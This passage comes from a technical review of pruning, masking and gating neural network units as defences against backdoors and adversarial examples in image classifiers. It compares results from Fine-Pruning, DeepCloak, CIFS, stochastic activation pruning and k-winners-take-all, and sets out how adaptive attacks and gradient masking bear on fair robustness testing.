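Pruning followed by fine-tuning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised accuracy on traffic signs. The attack success rates that remain for traffic signs look high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success. Liu and colleagues define the rate for that network as the proportional loss of accuracy that the trigger causes. A rate of 28.8% with a clean accuracy of 87.3% means the network still correctly classified about 62% of signs with a Post-it note.

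Two of the results don't fit the explanation very well. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the original face backdoor, although it should hardly have affected idle channels. Perhaps those channels were only nearly inactive on clean faces, so fine-tuning could still change them. In the speech network, pruning made a large difference even when the attacker had moved the backdoor into shared channels, so that deleting the decoys should have had little effect. The attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 52% without pruning and 0% with it. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning works equally well with and without pruning against an attacker who expects pruning, but that is true only for faces and, roughly, for traffic signs. Idle and shared channels are probably less distinct than the explanation requires.

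The method also comes without a guarantee. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied, and an attacker might find weights from which further training on clean data leads to a network that still contains the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly destroy the backdoor, since it would amount to training from scratch, but that is the expense the customer wanted to avoid. (Fine-tuning took a few minutes in these experiments, while training a large network such as AlexNet can take days.)

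### Backdoor units that are not idle

Later defences against backdoors have mostly replaced low activity with other ways to find the units responsible. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured what each filter contributes by deleting it and recording two changes in the loss:

clean loss change = (loss on clean images without the filter) − (loss on clean images with it)

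backdoor loss change = (loss on triggered images without the filter) − (loss on triggered images with it)

The backdoor loss is the loss on triggered images, measured against the label that the attacker wants. Deleting a filter that serves only the backdoor therefore changes this loss a lot and the loss on clean images very little. Li and colleagues plotted both changes for ResNet-18 networks under six different attacks. For some filters, both losses rose, which means that deleting them weakens the backdoor but also harms the classification of clean images. A defence that looks for units with little clean activity would tend to leave such filters in place.

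They also found that most backdoor filters have larger weights than clean filters with the same clean loss change. Pruning for compression often deletes the filters with the smallest weights first, so it would tend to spare a backdoor. Li and colleagues instead give each filter a mask value between 0 and 1 and choose the values that minimise

clean loss + λ · (sum over all filters of mask value × size of the filter's weights)

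The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Lowering the mask value of a large filter reduces that term the most, but if the network needs the filter to classify clean images, the clean loss rises and the mask value stays high. The defender then prunes the filters that end with low mask values, including large ones that the network doesn't need for clean images.

This was enough against older attacks such as BadNets. Some more advanced attacks, including DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. Li and colleagues therefore add a stage that trains the network to get clean images wrong. This shrinks the clean filters faster than the backdoor filters, so the backdoor filters are easier to find. They also add a stage that protects the most important clean filters. With both stages, they report better results than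 the previous leading method on more than ten attacks.

The assumption that large weights normally indicate importance may be weak. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of a network's weights with the 10% whose removal affected accuracy most. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance. However, they tested single weights, and the size of a whole filter could be a better guide to importance.

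Other methods select units for pruning by their sensitivity instead of their inactivity. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) reports that directly disturbing the units of a backdoored network makes it collapse unusually easily and tend to give the attacker's chosen label to clean images. The method prunes the units most sensitive to such disturbances, and it removed backdoors with as little as 1% of the clean data. CLP, another method that Li and colleagues describe, prunes channels whose output can change most in response to changes in their input.

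### Why success against backdoors does not carry over

A backdoor attacker has to hand over the trained network before the customer prunes it, and cannot retrain it afterwards to repair the damage. To evade pruning, the backdoor attackers in *Fine-Pruning* had to control the whole training process. An attacker who uses adversarial perturbations can act after the customer prunes the network, and only has to run the attack again to compute a new perturbation against the remaining units.

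Backdoors, unlike adversarial perturbations, also depend on training the network to connect a particular pattern with a wrong label. Clean images don't contain the pattern, so the connection can use units that do nothing else. Adversarial perturbations have to exploit what an ordinary network learned from clean images. The activation measurements described earlier suggest that these perturbations work mainly through units the network needs to recognise its classes, so a defender can't delete those units without impairing recognition.

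Finally, a trigger can be far larger than a perturbation. Suppose a unit's weighted input is −3 on every clean image, and a pair of sunglasses raises it by 10. The unit then outputs 7, which may be enough to change the label. If the perturbation budget lets an attacker raise the input by at most 2, the unit is locally dead around every clean image. Deleting it would remove the backdoor without affecting robust accuracy. Some of the dormant units whose pruning disables backdoors may be of this kind.

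Liu and colleagues call backdoors and adversarial perturbations fundamentally different attacks, because a backdoor attacker corrupts the training and has much more freedom in choosing the trigger. They conclude that defences against perturbations are unlikely to stop backdoors. Assuming that a defence against backdoors stops perturbations would be just as risky.

### Tests against perturbations

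Lim, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks Neurons for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea directly to perturbations. They pruned neurons that were inactive on clean images but fired on adversarial examples. They tried per-label and all-label pruning, and measured the gain in what they call "correction" performance.

| Data | Largest gain, per-label pruning | Largest gain, all-label pruning | Clean accuracy after pruning |
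|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 70.20% | above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.37% | 47.61% | lower than before |

These figures come from the abstract, which doesn't define "correction". *Method and apparatus of revising a deep neural network for adversarial examples*, a patent by the same four researchers (Son, Ko and colleagues), describes a device that counts how often each neuron fires on noisy data and on normal data, and uses both counts to correct the network. In the patent, correction means changing the network, so the score is probably the share of adversarial examples that the changed network labels correctly. It is unclear whether the gains are in percentage points or relative to a starting value. They are also the largest gains the researchers observed, so typical gains may have been much smaller.

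Pruning lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at least some of the pruned neurons were active on clean test images, since removing inactive ones would have had no effect. This would happen if the method selected neurons that activate much more often on adversarial examples than on clean images, as the patent's comparison of frequencies would allow. It would also happen if neurons that were inactive on the images used for selection became active on new ones. MNIST digits are simpler and more alike, which may be why pruning reduced accuracy so little there.

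Per-label pruning presumably makes a separate list of neurons for each class, while all-label pruning makes one list for the whole network. That would explain why the per-label gains are larger. For example, a neuron that responds to the digit 8 would be silent on clean 3s but fire when an attack makes the network classify a 3 as an 8. Per-label pruning for the digit 3 would delete this neuron and so block the attack, but all-label pruning would keep it because clean 8s activate it.

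But a network without its neurons for 8 will have trouble recognising real 8s. The defender would need a separate pruned network for each class, and would have to know an image's class before choosing a network. If the defender used the unpruned network's label to choose, an adversarial 3 labelled "8" would go to the network for 8s, which still has the neurons for 8. The all-label figures therefore better indicate what a single pruned network could achieve.

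The abstract also does not make clear whether the researchers computed new attacks after pruning. If they tested the pruned network on adversarial examples made for the original one, even a gain of 100% shows only that those examples stopped working. The method is especially prone to this problem because it uses adversarial examples to choose which neurons to delete. Deleting the neurons that one set of examples activates will tend to disable that set, but it may have little effect on a new set.

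Gannon's informal blog post *Pruning, cost functions and adversarial noise* is weaker evidence. Gannon pruned single weights from a fully connected MNIST network, starting with those with the smallest average product of weight and input over 2,000 test images. A weight whose input comes from a dead unit always multiplies zero, so this method removes much of what pruning inactive units would remove. With 81% of the weights gone, clean accuracy was still 98.0%, and accuracy under the chosen noise patterns had mostly improved. But accuracy began to fall again under some patterns while it was still rising under others. Gains in a convolutional network were much smaller. Gannon fixed the noise patterns in advance, did not recompute them for each pruned network, and showed only a selection of them.

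There appears to be no published study that removes only dead or dormant units from an image classifier and then uses PGD or AutoAttack to generate new adversarial examples against the pruned network. The ReLU pruning by Xiao and colleagues comes close, but it also removed the ReLU function from units that were nearly always active. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports gains of up to 4.29 percentage points, but these came from removing filters and layers in general and then fine-tuning on clean images.

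The missing experiment would need fairly little compute. A researcher could delete every unit that outputs zero on all the training images, without fine-tuning the remaining weights, and run PGD from the same random starting points on the original and pruned networks. Any real difference in robust accuracy would then have to come from the deleted units.

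## Masking or suppressing the units that attacks disturb most

Pruning by inactivity deletes the units that hardly respond to clean images. Other defences mask, dampen or stabilise the units that attacks change most, or whose changes most affect the label. Both approaches rest on the same attack-surface argument, but they often select opposite units. Suppose an attack raises one unit from 5 to 8 and another from 0 to 0.5. Pruning by inactivity deletes the second unit and keeps the first, while a defence that targets the largest change deletes the first. The latter defence would also keep a dead unit that no attack switches on.

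Attacks seem to work mainly through units in regular use, so masking the units that attacks disturb most is more likely to target the ones attacks rely on than pruning inactive units is, but it is also more likely to reduce accuracy on clean images.

### Deleting the most disturbed features

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, based a defence on the suggestion by Wang and colleagues to remove the features that change most under attack, on the theory that the task does not need them. For each feature just before the final classification layer, they compute

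v = Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g(x) is the list of features for a training image x, x′ is an adversarial version of that image, and the sum runs over the training images. A mask then sets the features with the largest totals to zero. The network needs no retraining.

The table gives their results under FGSM with ε = 10, apparently in brightness steps out of 255.

| Network | Features masked | Accuracy under FGSM, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
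|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 164 layers, CIFAR-10 | 1% of 256 | 29.6% to 39.2% | 94.3% to 93.7% |
| The same ResNet | 2% of 256 | 29.6% to 42.3% | 94.3% to 91.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 640 | 25.5% to 29.7% | 95.4% to 94.6% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 10% of 512 | 23.6% to 26.3% | 93.6% to 93.4% |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% of 200 | 55.9% to 58.4% | 98.3% to 98.1% |

In the 164-layer ResNet, masking 1% of the features, which is only two or three, raised accuracy under attack by almost ten points. But masking about five features lowered clean accuracy by three points, so at least some of the features that the attack disturbed were useful. Masking more than 2% brought no further gain under attack. In the other networks, masking a tenth of the features raised accuracy under attack by only two to four points.

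Gao and colleagues probably did not recompute the attack for the masked networks. They write that they generated adversarial samples for every test image and then "test all adversarial samples on each DNN model". This suggests, though they don't say so outright, that they made one set of images against the original network and reused it on the masked ones. If so, the gains measure resistance to a transfer attack. An attacker who knows the mask would ignore the deleted features and target the remaining 253 or so.

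Even a recomputed FGSM attack would be a weak test, because a network that resists a single gradient step can still fail against several. Gao and colleagues also tried a separate mask for each class, which did slightly worse than one mask for all classes when they removed few features. They suspect that separate masks bias the network towards certain labels.

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, also hoped to make networks more robust by pruning sensitive units, but they found that it did not work. Their score needs no adversarial images. It is the smallest change to a unit's output that would change the label if every other unit in its layer stayed the same. For a unit that feeds the logits directly, this is

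Δ = m / (v_other − v_true)

where m is the margin between the correct class and another, and v_true and v_other are again the unit's weights for the two. Suppose the correct class leads by 6. If the unit's weight for the other class is higher by 0.5, its output has to rise by 12 to change the label. If the difference is 3, a rise of 2 is enough. A low Δ therefore means a sensitive unit.

The damage that a unit does to the margin depends on both how far an attack moves the unit and how much that movement affects the label. DeepCloak's score measures only the first, and Δ measures only the second.

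In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Suri and Evans pruned the 20% of features with the lowest average Δ. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They saw the same trend in normally and adversarially trained networks, and no amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy. They regard this as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which networks have useful but non-robust features. If those features were the units with a low Δ, deleting them should have raised robustness. But a low Δ only means that a unit has a large influence on the label, and the unit may well respond to something that is hard to attack.

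Pruning the features with the highest Δ first is more relevant to inactive units. Suri and Evans removed nearly half of the features this way, and neither accuracy nor robustness changed much. When they ordered the 512 features of their CIFAR-10 networks from lowest to highest Δ, those beyond about the 400th hardly varied across the whole dataset, so the pruned half probably included most of the idle or constant features. This is fairly direct evidence that deleting such units does little to help or hurt an attacker, although Suri and Evans did not test them separately.

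The attack named in the paper's title picks one sensitive unit and calculates the output the network would give if only that unit changed by Δ. It then searches for an image within the perturbation budget that produces this output. Targeting a single unit fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 34.1% of images at ε = 8/255. Trying 16 units in turn fooled it on 99.9%, as many as PGD.

The attack only requires the final output to match, so the perturbation may change any number of units besides the chosen one. Its success therefore does not show that a handful of units are responsible for a network's vulnerability. The attack also succeeded with the nearly constant features, whose Δ is so large that probably no image could produce the required change. The chosen unit seems to serve mostly to select a target output.

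### Keeping the units but limiting their changes

A defender can also leave the units in place and train the network so that attacks disturb them less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, score units much as DeepCloak does, by the average absolute difference between a unit's outputs on clean and adversarial images. They do this in each layer and select the top 10%. They then retrain the network to minimise

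classification loss + λ · Σ |F(x) − F(x′)|

where F(x) is the output of a selected unit and the sum runs over all selected units. In VGG-16 they retrained only the last six of the 13 convolutional layers, which gave the best results.

They tried this penalty with an ordinary classification loss and with adversarial training. Both versions need adversarial images, because the penalty compares them with clean ones. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the PGD attack took ten steps.

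| Training of VGG-16 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.19% | 4.88% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, all units stabilised | 90.72% | 35.27% | 9.27% |
| Ordinary, most sensitive 10% stabilised | 91.29% | 42.68% | 16.95% |
| Adversarial | 85.16% | 46.96% | 46.04% |
| Adversarial, most sensitive 10% stabilised | 87.24% | 49.16% | 48.47% |

Stabilising only the most sensitive units worked better than stabilising all of them, so the score identifies units worth treating. But without adversarial training, the stabilised network appeared robust mainly to FGSM. It came within five points of the adversarially trained network under FGSM but was 29 points behind under PGD. When Zhang and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training, it added 2.4 points under PGD and improved clean accuracy. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the combination raised accuracy under PGD from 26.44% to 28.53%.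 These tests used only ten steps of PGD, and a stronger attack could erase gains this small.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that adversarial training made almost all units less sensitive to attacks, and they propose low sensitivity as an indicator of robustness. In most layers, however, artificial fog disturbed the adversarially trained network more than the ordinary one, yet the paper reports that the adversarially trained network was more accurate on foggy images (55.64%, compared with 33.64%). Unless the two accuracy figures are swapped, this is a counterexample, though Zhang and colleagues present it as further confirmation. Sensitivity also depends on the scale of a unit's outputs. Halving them all halves the unit's sensitivity, but doubling the next layer's weights for that unit compensates, so the network computes the same function and is exactly as easy to fool.

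After pruning failed, Suri and Evans also turned to training. They added one penalty on units whose weight for the correct class differs greatly from their weights for other classes, and another on units that supply a large share of the difference between two logits. The penalties spread the decision over many units and need no adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts made it misclassify 49.5% of images, compared with 50.7% for an adversarially trained network that had 78.3% clean accuracy.

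PGD missed many of the adversarial examples, so that result overstates the new network's robustness. The attack that tries 16 units in turn did better than PGD, succeeding on 66.9% of images, although it was weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network (47.9%). A likely cause of this reversal is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network also transferred well to the new one, which is another sign of gradient masking. The adversarially trained network was clearly more robust when each network was judged by the strongest attack reported against it.

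Adversarial training set more feature activations to zero than ordinary training did, while the penalties left nearly all units with nonzero activations. Of the two networks, the one with more idle features was more robust, which is the opposite of what we would expect if idle units were the main weakness.

Pravin and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, try to protect the disturbed units by strengthening them. They remove the filters in a network's first convolutional layer one at a time and measure accuracy after each removal. They call a filter "fragile" if removing it lowers accuracy more than average, and "null" otherwise. In one ResNet-50, 37% of the filters were fragile. On about 89% of the test images, FGSM changed the fragile filters' outputs more, on average, than the null filters' outputs. (The paper attributes these figures to MNIST in one place and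 to CIFAR-10 in another.) This result fits the other evidence that attacks mostly disturb units that matter for clean images.

Their defence simplifies the weights of the null filters, which they assume to contain noise, by limiting the largest components. It then multiplies the weights of the fragile filters by a factor slightly above 1, which is meant to force an attacker to use a larger perturbation to change them. But this multiplies a filter's clean output and the attacker's shift in that output by the same factor, so the relative shift is unchanged. Pravin and colleagues report that attacks became less concentrated on the fragile filters. Before the change, FGSM reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 from 75.87% to 58.88% at ε = 0.01, but they don't report robust accuracy after the change, so their conclusion that the method improves robustness lacks direct support.

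### Gating channels separately for each image

A channel that leads the network to misclassify one image may be essential for classifying another. Bai and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), which multiplies each channel by a factor that depends on the image. An auxiliary classifier attached to the layer helps determine how important each channel is. They train this classifier and the network together, using adversarial training.

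Yan and colleagues argue that CAS does not reliably suppress the channels that attacks exploit. Their own method, CIFS, computes the factors in three steps:

1. A small "probe" classifier makes a preliminary prediction from the layer's activations.
2. CIFS calculates how much a small increase in each channel would raise the sum of the probe's two highest logits. The result, g, is the channel's relevance.
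3. A function turns relevance into a factor that is never negative, and the network multiplies the channel by it.

One such function is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−10g)). A relevance of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.993 and leaves the channel almost unchanged, while −0.5 gives 0.007 and nearly switches it off. Yan and colleagues got better results with a softmax, which also scales up the most relevant channels relative to the rest. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.64% accuracy without gates, 49.87% with the sigmoid and 51.23% with the softmax.

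The probe considers two classes because an attack often pushes the correct class down only to second place. In the network without gates, the correct class came first for 46.62% of attacked images and was among the top two for 71.71%. When CIFS considered only the top class, an adversarial image that misled the probe also misled the whole network, and robust accuracy dropped to 47.24%.

These defences give an attacker an additional target, the gate, which can be easier to mislead than the final prediction. Yan and colleagues tested this by varying the weight of the auxiliary classifiers in the attack. The table shows the accuracy of two gated ResNet-18 networks under PGD with 100 steps. The network without gates scored 44.72%.

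| What the attack tries to mislead | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final prediction | 88.24% | 49.94% |
| The final prediction and both gates | 50.62% | 48.79% |
| Only the first gate | 43.22% | 52.82% |
| Only the second gate | 87.72% | 50.03% |

CAS was more accurate under an attack that ignored the gates than on clean images (86.73%), which is a clear sign that the attack was failing. When the attack targeted the final prediction and both gates, CAS was still about six points more accurate than the network without gates. But an attack that concentrated on the first gate brought its accuracy below that network's, so on this evidence CAS did not improve robustness.

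CIFS did better, with a lowest score over all the weightings of 48.70%, four points above the network without gates. ResNet-18 scored 44.00% without gates, 42.70% with CAS and 46.20% with CIFS under a reduced version of AutoAttack that used two attacks and 2,000 test images.

These figures come from the end of training, when adversarially trained networks are often less robust than they were earlier. At their best epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the ResNet-18 without gates reached 49.47% under 100-step PGD and the one with CIFS reached 49.76%. The larger WideResNet-28-10 reached 54.17% without gates and 52.03% with CIFS. Most of the benefit of CIFS thus came from preventing robust accuracy from declining late in training, and stopping earlier would achieve much the same. Yan and colleagues defend the comparison at the last epoch, and suggest that the larger network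 lost some of its capacity because CIFS suppresses redundant channels.

The benefit also depends on the type of adversarial training. With friendly adversarial training, which makes the training attacks stronger over time, CIFS raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 45.35% to 49.52%. With TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against stable predictions, CIFS lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%, so suppressing misleading channels does not seem to be a general remedy.

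### Masking without retraining

Some defences leave the trained weights unchanged and intervene only when an image arrives. Chen and colleagues found that attacks reduce the influence of a network's most influential units and increase that of the least influential. Their defence, neuron-level inverse perturbation, changes the image in a way designed to have the opposite effect.

Chen and colleagues use clean images to prepare a set of corrections that strengthen the most influential units and weaken the least influential. When a new image arrives, the defence compares its moderately influential units with those of typical clean images. It uses the similarity to choose a correction of suitable size, adds it to the image and classifies the result. They report a defence success rate about 1.45 times that of leading methods across 13 attacks, in about a sixth of the time. These ratios do not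 give a robust accuracy to compare with the figures for other defences. An attacker who knows the corrections can look for images that the network misclassifies even after correction, so the result against such an adaptive attack matters more than the number of attacks tested.

An earlier method, neuron selecting, switched units off class by class, and according to Chen and colleagues it worked on small datasets. Kulkarni and Weng also mask units class by class, in the layer before the final classification. They first rank all the units by their importance to each class. One way is to check how much the class's logit drops without the unit, as in their activation measurements. A faster way uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find the units that respond most to images matching the class name. For 512 units, the first method took 28 minutes and the second took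 two.

The network then classifies each image twice. The first pass gives a provisional label. In the second pass, a mask keeps the 50 units most important to that label and switches off nearly all the others in the layer. If an attack shifts the activations for a cat image towards "dog" but the first pass still labels the image "cat", the mask switches off most of the dog units that the attack activated.

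If the first pass wrongly labels an image "dog", the mask keeps the dog units and the defence reinforces the mistake. Because of this weakness, Kulkarni and Weng add a little random noise to the image in the first pass, in the hope of recovering the correct label. They tested the defence with nine attacks and counted an image as robust only if it survived all of them. Three attacks targeted the defended network, and six transferred perturbations from the undefended one. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for an already adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10, using the slower ranking.

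| Units kept in the second pass | Noise in the first pass | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no defence) | no | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| 50 important units | no | 85.33% | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 important units | yes | 85.17% | 59.61% | 57.88% |
| 50 random units | no | 85.23% | 56.14% | 56.12% |
| 50 random units | yes | 85.33% | 56.20% | 56.15% |

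Without noise, masking raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points, but this gain disappeared under the transfer attacks. With noise, masking raised worst-case accuracy by 1.76 points. The gain was between 0.9 and 1.7 points for five other CIFAR-10 networks and just under 0.9 for two ImageNet networks, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The gains are small, but Kulkarni and Weng tested masking more thoroughly than most defences of this kind have been tested. Under the same worst-case test, three earlier defences that also work without retraining usually lowered the robust accuracy of the original networks, and changed it by half a point at most.

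Even so, the remaining gain may partly reflect the fact that none of the nine attacks seems to target only the noisy first pass. Noise without a mask left worst-case accuracy at 56.14%, so this pass is about as easy to fool as the original network. An attack on it could make the defence choose the wrong mask more often, and might bring robust accuracy back towards 56%.

The random masks test the simplest attack-surface argument, that fewer active units give an attacker fewer ways to cause an error. They switched off more than 90% of the layer's 640 units in the second pass, yet worst-case accuracy changed by no more than 0.03 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed either, so the layer must be highly redundant. Any benefit from masking therefore came from removing the right units for each class, which permanent pruning can't do.

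## Random pruning of activations, and how a defence should be tested

The random masks that Kulkarni and Weng used as a control hardly changed robust accuracy. An earlier defence also switches off units at random, with a new mask every time the network runs. Its first results looked very good but did not hold up under stronger attacks, for reasons that apply to tests of any kind of pruning.

### Stochastic activation pruning

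Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treat attack and defence as a game. In games of this kind the best strategy is generally a random one, so they proposed a network whose active units an attacker cannot predict. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) works on an already trained network and needs no fine-tuning. It does the following in each layer:

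1. Compute the activations h₁, …, hₙ as usual. In a convolutional layer, each position in each channel's map counts separately.
2. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size, p_j = |h_j| / (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|).
3. Draw r times from these probabilities, putting each activation back after it comes up. Keep every activation that comes up at least once and set the rest to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by the chance that it would survive, which is 1 − (1 − p_j)ʳ.

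The table works this out for a layer with four units and four draws.

| Activation | Chance per draw | Chance of surviving | Output if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 97% | 6.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 76% | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 34% | 2.91 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | – |

The third unit usually outputs nothing, but about one time in three it outputs almost three times its normal value, so its average output is still 1. SAP preserves the average output of every other unit in the same way. If an attacker switches on a dormant unit and raises its output to 1, SAP will delete it most of the time and enlarge it the rest of the time, so the next layer still receives the full change on average, with added noise.

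Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's output over several runs in their experiments, which cancels much of the noise in the prediction. An attacker who computes a gradient from a single run still gets all of the noise.

They tested SAP on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, drawing as many samples from each layer as it had activations. At that setting, an activation of average size has about a 63% chance of being kept. The table shows accuracy under an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten random masks at each step.

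| Largest change per pixel, in steps out of 255 | Original network | SAP, attack computed on SAP | SAP, attack computed on the original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a budget of four brightness steps, SAP appears to raise robust accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%, while clean accuracy falls by 6.5 points. But the last column should have raised doubts about this gain, because perturbations computed for a different network did more damage to SAP than those computed for SAP. Dhillon and colleagues noticed this and attributed it to attacks on SAP being noisier and needing much more computation.

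The attack was also very short, with at most four steps, because it moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and stopped when it had used up the budget. Even the undefended network kept 31.0% accuracy under it.

### A re-test, and a correction to the re-test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked SAP again. They too averaged the gradient over ten random masks before each step, but ran their attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. They also fixed a numerical problem in which dividing by survival probabilities close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

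The re-test, however, contained an error. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, report that the re-implemented defence did not average its output over several runs. To keep clean accuracy at about 83% without averaging, the re-implementation needed twice as many draws per layer. An activation of average size then survives about 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the network that failed was a weakened version of SAP. Against the correct version, the same attack produced its intended wrong label on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

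Dhillon and Carlini then tried images computed on the original network, and 70% of them produced the intended label. This led them to a better attack. At each step they ran the image through the network with SAP switched on, but computed the gradient as if no unit had been dropped. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a part of the network that has no useful gradient with a similar part that has one. The attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at ε = 0.031.

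SAP does fail, but for a different reason than the one first given. The attack that worked relied on SAP behaving much like the original network. Averaging over ten masks was not enough to defeat it.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Another defence switches off the least active units for each image, without randomness. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets all others to zero. In a convolutional layer, the function selects these values from all positions and channels together. The main setting keeps 10% of the values.

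Suppose k is 2 and a layer has the values 5, 4.01, 4.00 and 1. The output is 5, 4.01, 0, 0. If a perturbation raises the third value by 0.02, the output becomes 5, 0, 4.02, 0. If the next layer multiplies the second unit by +1 and the third by −1, its weighted input drops by about 8. With ReLU, it would have dropped by 0.02.

A gradient describes only what happens before the next such jump. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng prove that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a tiny perturbation is very likely to change which units win. They designed the network this way so that its adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning that the examples still exist but gradient-based attacks cannot find them.

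Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found them anyway in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about ε = 8/255. The re-test covered only the two k-winners-take-all networks.

| Training | Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, first report | Robust accuracy, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
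| Ordinary | k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
| Adversarial | k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first extended PGD from 40 steps to 400. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss around clean images and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the brightness range. This made the slope at any one point useless, so they used the average slope over a wider area. They estimated this average at each of 100 steps from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, and the attack defeated the defence almost completely.

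The last row of the table shows the worst result for the defence. With ReLU, an adversarially trained network withstands standard attacks on 43.6% of images, but switching to k-winners-take-all reduced that to almost zero. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds the network's errors so that the network can learn from them. When the activation function makes the attack used in training fail, the network is trained on hardly any real adversarial examples.

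### Gradient masking

Both defences cause gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the network contains jumps or numerical faults, as with k-winners-take-all. It may also be random, as with SAP, or it may shrink to nothing or explode in a very long computation. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

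They list several signs of it:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

The last sign is the easiest to check. If every pixel may take any value (a budget of 255/255), the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy must fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes an iterative attack that left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy at that budget, so the attack had evidently failed.

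Ordinary pruning with a fixed mask adds neither randomness nor jumps to a ReLU network, so it is less likely to cause gradient masking than SAP is. But fine-tuning can still mask gradients by making the network so confident that the cross-entropy loss and its gradient round to zero. A gradient-based attack can also miss a dormant unit, as in the two-pixel example earlier, and the test then understates the benefit of pruning.

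### Conditions for a fair test of pruning

The most important condition is to recompute the attack on the pruned network. Perturbations computed on the unpruned network are still allowed, so accuracy on them is a valid upper bound on the pruned network's robust accuracy, but a loose one. Because they were designed for a different network, measured accuracy will usually rise after pruning even if worst-case accuracy is unchanged.

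Almost any change to the weights can return an attacked image to its correct class if it only just crossed the decision boundary, so a network retrained from a different random start would show a similar apparent gain in accuracy. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. Stochastic activation pruning kept 50.8% accuracy on transferred images at a budget of four brightness steps, but only 0.1% under the best attack at twice that budget.

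Dhillon and colleagues also tried permanently pruning the smallest weights and computing the attack on the pruned network. Light pruning made no real difference to robustness, and heavy pruning soon reduced clean accuracy. Their explanation is that an attacker can compute the smaller network's gradient, and the perturbation passes through the remaining weights.

The test should still include transfer attacks alongside the direct attack, because on SAP they caused errors that the direct attack missed. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. Another attack worth including, since it takes little compute, is to take the gradient from the unpruned network and check the label on the pruned one.

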